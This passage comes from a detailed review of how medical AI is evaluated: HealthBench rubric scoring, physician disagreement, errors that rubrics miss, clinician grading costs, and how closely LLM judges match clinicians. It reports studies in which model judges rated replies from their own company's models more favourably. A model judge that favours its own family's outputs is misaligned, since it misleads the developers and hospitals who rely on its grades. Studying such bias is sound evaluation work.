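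The gain from targeting could be large. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 inpatients and the ward's diagnosis is wrong for 200 of them. If experts review 250 cases chosen at random, they will find about 50 errors. If they review the 250 cases with the lowest scores and half of those diagnoses are wrong, they will find 125. These numbers are invented, and the real gain would depend on how well the scores separate right from wrong diagnoses on an ordinary ward, where disputed cases are less common than in VALID.

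In that example, 75 errors would still go unreviewed, including every case where the models and the ward made the same mistake, because the method flags only disagreements. Such shared mistakes are plausible because the models rely on the ward doctors' notes, so a symptom that nobody recorded is missing for both. As with the senior review in the MAIRA-X study, experts would also have to check a random sample of the unflagged cases to estimate how many errors remained.

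## Physicians writing and applying rubrics: HealthBench

For HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, physicians listed what a good answer should and shouldn't contain, and a language model checks each new answer against the list. In VALID, specialists wrote the right answer for each patient, and a jury of models compared other answers with it. VALID's method suits a diagnosis, but a parent's question about a child's fever has many good answers. Physicians also checked some HealthBench answers themselves, and their 60,896 judgements show how often doctors agree that an answer meets a written criterion.

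### How the score works

HealthBench consists of 5,000 text conversations between a chatbot and a patient or clinician. The model under test writes the next reply in each. According to *Medmarks* (2026), most of the conversations are synthetic, and physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, and that the rubrics contain 48,562 different criteria.

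Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) quotes two examples: "States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections" adds 7 points, and "Recommends a double-dose of warfarin after missing a dose" subtracts 8. A judge model, GPT-4.1 in OpenAI's own tests, determines whether the reply meets each criterion. The score is the reply's net points divided by the total positive points available.

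Suppose a patient has missed a dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, and the rubric has three criteria: +10 for advising the patient to call the clinic that manages the treatment, +5 for listing signs of bleeding, and −8 for recommending a double dose. A reply that recommends both calling the clinic and taking a double dose, but doesn't list signs of bleeding, earns 10 − 8 = 2 points out of a possible 15, or 13%.

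| What the reply contains | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Call the clinic | 10 | 67% |
| Call the clinic, signs of bleeding, double dose | 7 | 47% |
| Signs of bleeding | 5 | 33% |
| Call the clinic, double dose | 2 | 13% |
| Double dose | −8 | −53% |

Good points can offset dangerous ones under this rule. The reply in the second row tells the patient to take a double dose but scores higher than the thin but harmless reply in the third. A model's overall score is an average over thousands of replies, so it is a poor measure of how many were dangerous.

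The method saves physicians about 800 hours for each model tested, assuming they would need a minute to check each of the 48,562 criteria. Other researchers can also reuse the rubrics without hiring physicians. In September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues applied them to 3,474 of the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. The overviews earned 38% of the available points. Among overviews whose rubrics listed a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22% made that claim.

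Scores are comparable only if the same judge produced them. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, an open-source version from the UK AI Security Institute, uses the smaller GPT-4o-mini as its judge. GPT-3.5 scored 0.22 in this version, compared with 0.16 in OpenAI's paper, while GPT-4o scored 0.32 in both. On 250 conversations from a subset that tests critical behaviours, OpenAI's o1 model had an error rate of 20%, compared with 8% in OpenAI's paper.

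### Doctors last on one test and first on another

OpenAI also had physicians write replies. Without AI help they scored 0.13, compared with 0.60 for o3, OpenAI's best model at the time. When they could work from replies by the April 2025 models, they scored 0.48, against 0.49 for the models' replies alone. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports OpenAI's caveat that doctors don't normally answer questions in the style of a chatbot. The mix of criteria probably lowered the physicians' scores too. Completeness accounts for 39% of the criteria and accuracy for 33%, so a correct two-sentence reply will miss many points.

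Doctors outscored models on *MedRealMM* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a test built from 5,620 real consultations at JD Health, a Chinese online hospital, in which patients had uploaded images such as photographs or laboratory reports. A language model drafted a rubric for each case, and physicians sent back corrections until they approved it. Leading models scored 14 to 20 points higher with the images than without them. This is much clearer evidence that models use images than the exam questions provided, though the team had selected moments in the consultations where the image mattered.

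The treating doctor's reply scored higher than the replies of all 19 models. Two Claude models met more of the positive criteria than the doctors did, but they also triggered more penalties. The design may have helped the doctors. The model that drafted the rubrics was given the doctor's reply, although physicians removed or revised criteria that were too close to it. The rubrics also enforced the platform's length limits, which its doctors were used to. On a separate sample of 200 cases, the doctors and the best model both scored about 50%, while physicians with ample time and reference books scored 60%.

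Rubrics favour long replies when they reward completeness and short ones when they enforce a length limit, so scores from either kind don't establish whether doctors or models give patients better advice.

### How often physicians agree

For part of HealthBench, OpenAI defined 34 general criteria for important behaviours, such as referring an emergency, and had several physicians validate them. Physicians then graded models' replies against these "consensus criteria". In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (February 2026), Borgohain and Mariathas reanalysed grades from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one reply paired with one criterion. Of these cases, 94% had exactly two graders. The physicians judged the criterion met 77% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

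At that pass rate, chance alone would produce about 65% agreement (0.77 × 0.77 + 0.23 × 0.23), compared with the roughly 78% observed. Borgohain and Mariathas do not report a kappa for the physicians, but a rough calculation from their figures gives only about 0.4 ((0.78 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65)).

OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another. Agnoli and colleagues reproduced that result on 3,000 of the graded examples. They used macro F1, which gives equal weight to the "met" and "not met" labels and is 1 when two graders match perfectly. GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 against the physicians, who scored 0.68 against one another.

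The physicians' grades cover only the 34 general criteria, so they don't measure how well doctors would agree on the tens of thousands written for single conversations. Agreement may be higher on those, because it is easier to decide whether a reply names a particular drug than whether it gives a suitable amount of detail.

### What the 81.8% contains

Borgohain and Mariathas then asked where the variation in the labels comes from. They used a linear mixed model, a type of regression that divides variation among named sources. Here each label, 1 for met and 0 for not met, is the sum of four parts:

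$$\text{label} = \text{overall average} + \text{physician} + \text{criterion} + \text{remainder}$$

Differences in how lenient physicians were in general accounted for only 2.4% of the variance, and differences in how easy the criteria were to meet accounted for 15.8%. Neither factor explained the remaining 81.8%.

The paper treats that remainder as noise in the physicians' judgement, but some of it is variation between the replies being graded, which the equation has no term for. Suppose two physicians grade two replies on whether they tell the user to go to hospital, and both agree that one reply does and the other does not. The labels differ between the replies, but neither the physician nor the criterion explains that difference, so it ends up in the remainder.

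The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the remainder is of this kind. For labels of 1 and 0, the variance between physicians grading the same case is half the rate at which pairs disagree, so 0.22 / 2 = 0.11. The total variance is 0.77 × 0.23, or about 0.177. Physicians differing over the same case therefore account for about 62% of the variance, and differences between cases for the other 38%. Taking out the physician and criterion parts leaves this division:

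| Source of variation in the labels | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| How lenient the physician is in general | 2.4% |
| How easy the criterion is to meet | 15.8% |
| Remainder: real differences between cases | about 22% |
| Remainder: physicians differing over the same case | about 60% |

So about a quarter of the remainder comes from physicians agreeing on which replies are good and which are bad. Disagreement over particular cases is still by far the largest source, and differences in how lenient physicians are overall hardly matter. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven unusually inconsistent physicians, the share of split cases fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Screening out harsh or erratic graders is therefore unlikely to improve agreement much.

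Some of that 60% could come from individual physicians grading inconsistently. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't separate lasting differences of opinion between physicians from judgements that the same physician might reverse a week later.

### What predicts a split

Physicians split most often over borderline replies. They split on only 1.9% of cases where nearly all the grades for a reply were favourable, compared with 38.5% where fewer than half were. Part of this difference arises because the quality measure comes from the same grades, so a case with one favourable and one unfavourable grade automatically counts as both middling and split. When the researchers measured a reply's quality without the case in question, quality explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

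How well physicians agree also depends on which model wrote the answers. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, two groups of physicians applied the same rubrics to answers from 23 model runs. Their agreement, measured by macro F1, fell below 0.6 in about 6% of cases for the three models with the best agreement, compared with 29% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Missing information is the more useful predictor. In a separate exercise, physicians had labeled HealthBench conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained, and Borgohain and Mariathas matched 8,526 graded cases to these labels.

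| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Medicine has no settled answer | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

The odds of a split are the share of split cases divided by the share of unanimous ones. The odds are 0.28 / 0.72 when context is missing and 0.132 / 0.868 when there is no uncertainty, which gives an odds ratio of 2.55 before rounding. For real medical ambiguity, the odds ratio was 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25). Physicians can apparently agree on whether a reply handles an open question well, for instance by admitting that the evidence is mixed, even when they might disagree on the answer.

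The comparison doesn't prove that missing context causes the disagreements. Conversations with missing context are probably graded on different criteria, such as whether the reply asked the right follow-up question, and those criteria may be harder to judge in any conversation. The published analysis does not appear to adjust for this.

Disagreement varied slightly across 26 specialties, but none of the 300 pairs of specialties differed significantly. Physicians also disagreed about as often on cases in their own field as on others. This second result is weak because the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded.

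### Writing better cases and criteria

Given the result about missing context, a case meant to test treatment advice should include the patient's age, current drugs, how long the symptoms have lasted, and anything else graders would otherwise have to assume. A case meant to test whether the model notices a gap should leave that gap in, and the criterion should name the question the model ought to ask. Writers have no reason to avoid contested medical questions for the sake of agreement between graders.

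Borgohain and Mariathas call the likely benefit modest because the uncertainty labels explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, but the gain could be larger than that figure suggests. Physicians split on about 19% of these 8,526 cases. If they had split on the cases with missing context only as often as on those with no uncertainty, the overall rate would have been about 13%, nearly a third lower. This is a best case because it assumes the missing context caused the whole difference.

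The criteria themselves can also be flawed. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, examined rubrics that bundle several requirements into one criterion, mainly in HealthBench Professional, a later OpenAI test based on clinicians' real chats. If a criterion awards 6 points for mentioning "at least one of" three warning signs, a reply that mentions one gets all 6. If the criterion is split into three worth 2 points each, the same reply gets 2. If a criterion instead requires "all of" the signs, a reply that mentions two gets no points, but it would get partial credit if the criterion were split.

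Dixit and Hosseini split the bundled criteria and regraded the same replies. Scores for six models fell by 0.6 to 2.9 points, depending on the model and the judge, but the models stayed in the same order. Bundling therefore matters little to a developer choosing between models, but more to a hospital that requires a minimum score. Splitting isn't always right either, because one warning sign may be all the patient needs, and a clinician has to decide that.

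### Errors that no criterion covers

Physicians write a rubric before they know what a future model will get wrong. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They had o3 answer HealthBench questions, used a second model to insert one clinical error into each answer, and scored both versions with the original rubric. Twelve reviewers, including doctors, medical students, physiotherapists and a pharmacist, checked a sample of 117 pairs. In 80% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's management.

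| Error inserted | Score fell | Score unchanged | Score rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% |
| Advice to wait when the patient needs care | 72.8% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Wrong treatment | 60.5% | 34.0% | 5.6% |
| Important step left out | 33.6% | 55.8% | 10.6% |
| Wrong dose | 19.9% | 68.5% | 11.6% |
| Wrong numerical threshold | 15.8% | 71.9% | 12.3% |

Adding an error should never raise the score, so the last column probably reflects inconsistency in the judge. If that inconsistency lowers scores as often as it raises them, the rubrics detected only about 20% of all the errors (31.1 − 11.2) and 8% of the wrong doses.

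The pattern by type makes sense because a physician writing a rubric about chest pain will think of a reply that tells the patient to wait, but can't list every wrong dose of every drug a model might mention. The reviewers had strongly agreed that errors in doses and thresholds could change care. A clinician who read the whole answer might spot them, but the judge had been told to look for something else.

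For 380 pairs where the two versions had tied, Farrow and colleagues also had a model check each factual claim against web searches. It usually flagged the inserted error, but it also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers. Some of those claims may have been real mistakes, since nobody had verified the original answers.

### A rubric for every patient encounter

HealthBench tests general-purpose chatbots on mostly invented conversations. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) also uses clinician-written rubrics, but to test a single product. Hyperscribe, made by the health records company Canvas Medical, listens to a consultation and drafts entries for the patient's chart. Twenty clinicians wrote rubrics for 823 encounters, 736 of them real, with two clinicians working separately on each.

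The clinician read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five of Hyperscribe's notes, and picked the best and the worst. The clinician then wrote weighted criteria, typically five, and a scoring model used them to score each note three times. The team accepted a rubric only if the best note's lowest score was higher than the worst note's highest, so the scores had to match the clinician's preference every time.

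The team accepted only rubrics that separated the best note from the worst, a sensible check that HealthBench's rubrics did not have to pass in this form. The accepted rubrics scored the best note a median of 83 points above the worst, but this headline result is less impressive because the team had chosen them for separating those same two notes. Only 3,060 of the 5,797 rubrics that the clinicians created passed. Some may have failed because the notes were about equally good. One clinician described having to find "a distinction without meaningful difference".

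Using rubrics took much less clinician time than scoring every note by hand would have. The clinicians spent 919 hours in total, and the scoring model then used the rubrics to grade seven versions of Hyperscribe, with ten notes per encounter for each version. It produced over 216,000 scores, including some from rubrics written by a model. At two minutes per score, clinicians would have needed about 7,200 hours. The team puts the cost of a clinician's rubric at $29.50, counting all accepted rubrics. Dividing the 919 hours by only the 1,646 rubrics in the final set gives about $56 each at the same hourly rate.

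A model-written rubric cost 2 cents, so the team also tested whether clinicians needed to write the rubrics. For the first four versions of Hyperscribe, note rankings agreed more between two clinicians' rubrics (Kendall's tau of 0.47 to 0.57) than between a clinician's and a model's (0.34 to 0.44). For the last three versions, tau was 0.38 to 0.43 between two clinicians' rubrics and 0.42 to 0.46 between a clinician's and a model's, so the model's rubrics agreed with clinicians' about as well as clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other.

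About two-thirds of that catching up occurred because the clinicians' rubrics agreed less with each other. The notes had improved so much that at least a quarter of the scores were 100%, which left little to rank. Shah and colleagues attribute the rest to better model-written rubrics. But they describe only one set of 823 model-written rubrics, all from o3, so the notes seem to have changed, not the rubrics. Canvas Medical funded the study and employed or contracted several of its authors.

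The method misses some of what a clinician would notice when reading the note. All the weights are positive, whereas HealthBench allows penalties, so a note with an invented symptom loses points only if the symptom makes it fail a criterion, such as one for accuracy. In a companion paper, *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), the clinicians report that treatment plans were hard to turn into criteria and that their rubrics for them tended to be generic. They also had trouble with patients' emotions and with notes that recorded a clinician's personal anecdote as the patient's history. A doctor using Hyperscribe found a similar error in an otherwise "near perfect" note, which attributed a father's psychiatric problems to the patient.

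## What grading costs, and how far model judges can replace clinicians: the Rwanda study

Physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics once, and a model judge applies them to each new system, because having physicians grade every system would be slow and expensive. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much clinicians' time costs and how closely the judge's grades match those clinicians would give. In a study of medical advice in Rwanda, the best of five model judges matched clinicians on only 4 of 11 criteria. Other studies have found much closer agreement, mostly on easier tasks.

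### How the bill adds up

The cost of clinician grading is a product of four numbers:

$$\text{cost} = \text{outputs} \times \text{graders} \times \frac{\text{minutes per output}}{60} \times \text{hourly pay}$$

Suppose a hospital tests a model on 300 cases and has three clinicians grade each output. If each grading takes ten minutes and a clinician costs $150 an hour, the work takes 150 hours and costs $22,500, or $75 per output. Comparing ten models costs $225,000. Whenever a developer changes a model, the hospital has to pay clinicians again to grade the new outputs. Using one grader per output would cut the cost by two-thirds, but the hospital couldn't tell whether a second clinician would have agreed.

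These figures are assumptions, but the time and pay are realistic. Clinicians spent about nine and a half minutes writing each Hyperscribe rubric, and the published cost implies they were paid roughly $100 an hour. At that rate, the cost of the 300 cases would fall to $15,000. Writing a rubric is a different task from grading, so this is only a rough guide.

Long outputs take longer to grade. *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) estimates that one model's answers to 40 detailed cases about blood vessel devices can fill 400 to 500 pages. At two minutes a page, grading would take 20 to 25 minutes per case. The graders would also need expertise in three specialties, and few doctors have all three.

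Short answers are quick to grade, but a study may need many grades. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians graded models' answers to medical students' flashcards, giving 52,965 ratings in total. At an assumed 30 seconds per rating, that is about 440 hours, or $66,000 at $150 an hour. All ten physicians were investigators on the study. Investigators' grading time may never be billed, which may be one reason studies seldom publish their grading costs.

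### Writing answers is a separate cost

Studies more often publish the cost of having a clinician write an answer for comparison than the cost of grading. In the Kenyan study *Benchmarking Large Language Models and Clinicians Using Locally Generated Primary Healthcare Vignettes*, each clinician's answer cost $3.35 and each model's answer cost between 0.8 and 1.7 cents, so the models were roughly 200 to 400 times cheaper. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that models in Rwanda were over 500 times cheaper per response than local clinicians.

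Neither ratio includes grading, which can cost more than all the answers together. The Kenyan study compared five models and a group of clinicians on 507 cases, giving 3,042 answers. The clinicians' answers cost about $1,700 and the models' at most $43. If grading an answer took as long as writing one and paid the same, having one grader score every answer would cost about $10,200.

A model judge would nearly eliminate that expense. It reads a question and an answer and returns scores, so it should cost about as much as generating an answer. At 1.7 cents per grading, three model judges could score the hospital's 300 outputs for about $15 instead of $22,500. A judge that reasons at length or reads many images would cost more, but still far less than a clinician.

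### Six clinicians and five judges in Rwanda

*Human Evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a preprint, tested whether model judges are good enough to replace clinicians. Six expert clinicians and five models scored answers to real questions from Rwandan community health workers about clinical decisions. People wrote some of the answers, and AI models wrote the others. The graders used 11 criteria adapted from Google's criteria for Med-PaLM 2, an earlier medical model.

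The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, gave scores equivalent to the clinicians' on four criteria. GPT-5 consistently scored too harshly and Gemini 2.5 Pro too leniently. The researchers also combined judges into juries to offset these biases, but this made the scores equivalent on only one more criterion.

Averaging scores in a jury can cancel out one judge's harshness with another's leniency. If clinicians would give an answer a 4, for example, scores of 3.4 and 4.6 average to the right result. If consistent harshness or leniency had been the main problem, the juries should have fixed the scores on more than one criterion. The judges probably also differed from the clinicians in ways that varied from answer to answer, or shared the same mistakes. The VALID researchers recalibrated their jury to correct its harshness, but this works only if clinicians have already scored a good number of the outputs.

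The model judges also did substantially worse and were less cost-effective when the text was in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language, instead of English. Part of the extra cost may come from how models tend to split words in less common languages into more tokens, which raises the price.

The models that wrote answers handled Kinyarwanda better than the model judges did. Rutunda and colleagues collected 5,609 questions from 101 community health workers in four districts, and experts graded 524 question-and-answer pairs. The best model, Gemini-2, averaged 4.49 out of 5, which was 0.83 points higher than local general practitioners. The models' scores fell only slightly in Kinyarwanda and stayed above the clinicians'. This study and the judging study tested different models, so the comparison is loose. But a health ministry could end up with a chatbot that gives decent advice in Kinyarwanda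 and no cheap way to check it.

Some criteria are also poor tests of a judge because nearly every answer scores well on them. In the Kenyan study, physicians' ratings for avoiding demographic bias averaged 4.86 out of 5 for the clinicians' answers and at least 4.91 for each model's answers. A judge that gave every answer full marks would be within 0.14 points of those averages but would miss every biased answer.

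*Human Evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* describes expert clinicians' ratings as highly inconsistent. The model judges were measured against those ratings, so the inconsistency may partly explain why they failed on most criteria.

### Which clinician should a judge match?

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) shows how much the choice of clinician matters. The study took 50 HealthBench conversations and deleted the second half of the user's last message. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash then replied to each conversation. A reply was good if it pointed out the missing information, asked a question or qualified its advice, and bad if it answered confidently as if nothing were missing. The same four models then judged all 200 replies.

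Two independent clinicians graded 50 of the replies without knowing which model had written them or what the judges had decided. The stricter clinician approved 26 and the more lenient one 35, and their chance-corrected agreement (kappa) was 0.47. The published figures compare each of the other graders with the stricter clinician.

| Grader | Share of the 50 replies approved | Approved, but stricter clinician rejected | Rejected, but stricter clinician approved |
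|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter clinician | 52% | | |
| More lenient clinician | 70% | 11 | 2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 9 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | 12 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% | 16 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 17 | 1 |

All four model judges were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but so was the other clinician. Only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than both. A hospital that had hired only the lenient clinician would have found no problem with Gemini's 72% approval rate, because the two approved almost the same number of replies. They still disagreed about whether 15 of the 50 replies were safe, with 8 disagreements in one direction and 7 in the other.

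Requiring all four model judges to agree helped, but not enough to replace a clinician. Of the 31 replies that all four approved, the stricter clinician rejected eight (74% agreement) and the more lenient one rejected five (84%). Unanimous rejection looked more reliable, because both clinicians also rejected all six replies that the four judges rejected, but six is a very small number.

The automatic deletion often cut messages off mid-word, and some of the shortened questions were still answerable. Afrasyab therefore picked out the 28 replies to clinical questions where important information was missing. The judges approved 79% of these on average, compared with 46% for the stricter clinician and 68% for the more lenient one. Both gaps were wider than in the full set, so the clumsy cuts do not explain the judges' leniency. Afrasyab, who works for a company, chose the replies alone, and another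 physician might have picked different ones.

### Judges from the same company as the model

A judge may also favour models from its own company, which matters for HealthBench because OpenAI uses one of its own models as the judge. Afrasyab found that GPT-5.5 approved 86% of its own replies, while the other three judges approved 70% of them on average. GPT-5.5 was also more lenient in general, approving the other three models' replies about 5 percentage points more often than the other judges did. That leniency leaves about 11 points of the 16-point gap unexplained.

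The same calculation gives 11 points for Gemini, 4 for Grok and −2 for Claude. To test whether the overall pattern could be due to chance, Afrasyab reassigned the "own" judges in every possible way and recalculated the effect each time. The p-value was 0.04, the lowest this test can produce, because four judges can be assigned to four models in only 24 ways (1/24 ≈ 0.04). However, the study is small, and GPT-5.5's effect was not significant on its own.

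The effect was still large enough to change a ranking. When GPT-5.5 was the only judge, it rated its own replies overconfident in 14% of cases, which put it second of the four models. When only the other three judges were used, they rated its replies overconfident in 30% of cases, and GPT-5.5 fell behind Grok.

Philipp and colleagues found a similar pattern in a much larger dataset. Four of the five judges that graded their own answers rated them 8 to 16 percentage points more favourably than judges from other model families did. The fifth, a small Qwen model, rated its own answers 4 points less favourably. In five of six comparisons, judges also favoured answers from a different model in their own family. However, the study did not subtract each judge's general leniency, so some of the apparent favouritism may come from judges that rate every model's answers generously.

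Dinc and Ardic found the opposite, with each model scoring the other above itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave GPT-4o 455 points out of 480 and itself 441, while GPT-4o gave Claude 446 and itself 409. The two judges differed mainly in how they applied the rubric. Gemini 1.5 Pro had answered about the wrong patient at least 15 times. Claude gave these answers partial credit if the reasoning was good, and awarded Gemini 431 points overall. GPT-4o gave them almost no credit and awarded 273. Across all the models' answers, the ICC between the two judges was only 0.15.

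GPT-4o's interpretation of the rubric seems better for safety, because advice that is sound for one patient can harm another. But no clinicians graded the answers, so we don't know which judge they would have agreed with. A developer who had used only one of these judges would not have known that the rubric was ambiguous.

Avoiding favouritism is one reason to choose a judge from another company, and avoiding shared blind spots is another. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a scoping review, warns that a model and a judge from the same family may miss the same errors. If GPT models tend to miss a certain drug interaction, a GPT judge will pass an answer that overlooks it. Telling the judge to be stricter would not help, because it can't detect the error. An outside judge reduces this risk but probably doesn't eliminate it, since companies train their models on much of the same text.

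### Agreement without caution

Measured by average agreement alone, the best model judge in the German flashcard study did about as well as a physician. Philipp and colleagues had five models fill in the missing words on 3,800 cards, and the ten physicians and nine model judges then marked each answer correct or incorrect. The researchers compared each physician with the consensus of the other nine and found an average kappa of 0.709. Gemini 3 Flash, the best judge, reached 0.694 against the consensus of all ten, while the weakest, a small Gemma model, reached 0.327.

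Graders could also abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two judges with the highest kappas, never abstained in 19,000 answers. Two small models abstained on 4% to 6% of answers, but not clearly more often on the hardest questions.

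Kappa doesn't reflect this difference because the researchers left abstentions out of the calculation. The difference may not be a fault in the judges. Most of the physicians worked in neurology departments, while the cards covered medicine in general, so the physicians had good reason to skip some questions, and a model with broader knowledge may have less reason to. But when a physician abstains, the hospital knows to find another specialist, which it can't learn from a judge that always gives a verdict.

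Disagreement between judges could serve as a substitute. In the missing-information study, the judges split two to two, or three to one in favour, on ten replies. The stricter clinician approved two of these, and the more lenient one approved six. A hospital could send such cases to a clinician instead of letting the majority decide.

Majority voting barely improved the accuracy of the verdicts. Philipp and colleagues searched for the best combination of judges and found a group of five whose vote reached a kappa of 0.695, only 0.001 higher than Gemini 3 Flash alone, even though they chose the group using the same questions they scored it on. In the missing-information study, GPT-5.5 alone approved 17 replies that the stricter clinician rejected, and requiring all four judges to approve a reply cut that number to 8. The study had only 50 replies, so this approach is promising but not established.

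### When the judge doesn't see the image

A text-only judge can grade multimodal outputs well if the question doesn't depend on the image. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?*, Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested five models on public skin photographs and on 5,811 hospital cases. A GPT-4o judge checked whether any of a model's first three diagnoses matched the dermatologist's. Dermatologists made the same check on a sample of responses, with the photograph in front of them. Measured against their verdicts, the judge had an F1 of 0.87 to 0.88.

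The check compared two lists of disease names, so the image was irrelevant, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. Dermatologists agreed with about 95% of the matches the judge declared. The judge missed nearly one in five of the matches they accepted, perhaps partly because they could credit any diagnosis in the response, not just the first three. The sample was also small. The rate reported for the hospital cases could come from as few as 21 accepted matches, of which the judge found 17.

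The dermatologists also rated two qualities that depend on the image, which the judge did not rate: whether the description was factually accurate, and whether it picked out features that pointed to the right diagnosis. The dermatologists agreed less on these. On the public photographs, their ICC was 0.94 for whether the diagnosis was correct, but 0.58 for factual accuracy and 0.63 for picking out the right features. The judge therefore did well on the part of the grading that the dermatologists found easiest to agree on.

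On the hospital cases, MedGemma, a Google medical model, scored above 4 out of 5 for picking out the right features when its diagnosis was correct and below 1.3 when it was wrong. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models fail mainly because they don't extract the right details from the photograph. They may be right, but the dermatologists knew the correct diagnosis when they rated the descriptions. A response that names the wrong disease will tend to describe that disease's features, so part of the gap comes from the criterion itself.

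Giving the judge the image does not solve the problem by itself. *MedGEN-Bench* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used Lingshu-32B, a medical model that can read images, as the judge. It scored answers to questions about scans, as well as medical images that other models had edited or generated. Three clinicians, from radiology, ultrasound and pathology, rated 1,000 of the same cases.

| What the graders scored from 1 to 5 | Weighted kappa, judge and clinicians | Average gap in points |
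|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.595 | 0.95 |
| Anatomy | 0.516 | 1.02 |
| Clinical findings | 0.484 | 1.19 |
| Invented or missing content | 0.478 | 1.21 |

The judge was least reliable on invented and missing content, the criterion most relevant to safety. The researchers don't appear to report how closely the three clinicians agreed in this comparison, so it is hard to say how much better any judge could have done.

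Yang and colleagues also used a different model, GPT-4o, to decide which records were good enough to include in the benchmark. On 1,000 test records, GPT-4o agreed with the experts 71% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.315. It then screened the other 8,000 records without expert review and kept 5,654. In the test, experts had rejected 84 of the 648 records that GPT-4o kept, or 13%. At that rate, more than 700 of the 5,654 would have failed expert review.

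### Where judges do as well as doctors

Model judges do better when they work from text and have something specific to compare it with. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Model Response Concordance with Human Specialist Responses* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used 40 real eConsults from Stanford, in which one physician sends a specialist a written question about a patient. GPT-4.1 drafted a reply to each. Three internists and several model judges then decided whether the draft agreed with the specialist's own reply.

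The best judge, DeepSeek R1, reached a kappa of 0.75 against the majority vote of the three internists. Wu and colleagues compare this with the internists' agreement with the majority, which ranged from 0.69 to 0.90. That comparison favors the internists, because each one's vote helped to form the majority. If three people voted by tossing coins, each would agree with the majority 75% of the time, giving a kappa of 0.5, although their kappa with one another would be zero.

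Comparing individuals avoids the problem, and the judge comes out ahead.

| | Kappa |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 with each internist | 0.65, 0.61, 0.55 |
| Each pair of internists | 0.59, 0.57, 0.34 |

So Wu and colleagues' favourable conclusion holds, and on the fairer comparison it is stronger than they claim. The main weakness is the sample of only 40 cases, which gives the judge's 0.75 a 95% confidence interval of 0.47 to 0.90. DeepSeek R1 was also the best of several judges tried on those same cases. Specialists can be wrong too, so agreement with one doesn't show that the judge is right.

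One alternative method did worse, reaching a kappa of only 0.40. The team had a model break each draft into about 25 claims and check each against the specialist's reply. This may be partly because the specialists had not addressed about half of the claims, and because the method gave every claim equal weight. The internists said one or two key points, such as whether to start a new drug, usually decided their judgment.

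*Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025) tested a larger set of text outputs. Its method, MedVAL, trains a model to compare a text with its source and rate the risk from 1 (none) to 4 (high). Twelve physicians rated 840 texts, including summaries of radiology findings and Spanish translations of hospital notes. On 90 texts that several physicians had rated, GPT-4o was no worse than a single physician in a statistical test that allowed a margin of five F1 points. Both were scored against the physicians' majority rating, which again included the rating of the physician being compared, so any bias from this would have favoured the physician.

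But the researchers had asked the models that wrote the texts to include anything from no errors to severe ones, so the texts differed more in risk than they would in ordinary use. Grading is easier for both people and models when some outputs are plainly dangerous, which may help explain why the physicians agreed unusually well. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.85, compared with about 0.1 or less for harm in the cancer CT study by Phadke and colleagues, where nearly all the texts were good.

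The judge also missed a fair number of unsafe texts. GPT-4o caught 83.5% of the texts that physicians considered unsafe before MedVAL training and 79.2% after, although training reduced its false alarms and made it better at telling the four risk levels apart. A hospital that mainly wants to catch dangerous documents might prefer the version without MedVAL training, despite its lower overall score.

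Aali and colleagues also tried their method on MEDEC, a separate test of finding and correcting medical errors. GPT-4o's accuracy was 58.0% before training, a figure they took from MedHELM, a public leaderboard for medical language models, and 63.3% after. The tasks differ, but the result is a reason not to assume that a judge that catches one kind of error will catch another.

### What it costs to check a judge

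These results suggest testing each judge against clinicians on the outputs that it will be grading, and doing so separately for each model if the aim is to compare models. The number of outputs that clinicians need to grade depends on how small a bias the hospital wants to detect. If the judge and the clinicians disagree on a share $d$ of outputs, the number needed to measure the judge's bias to within a margin $m$, with 95% confidence, is roughly

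$$n = d \times \left(\frac{1.96}{m}\right)^2$$

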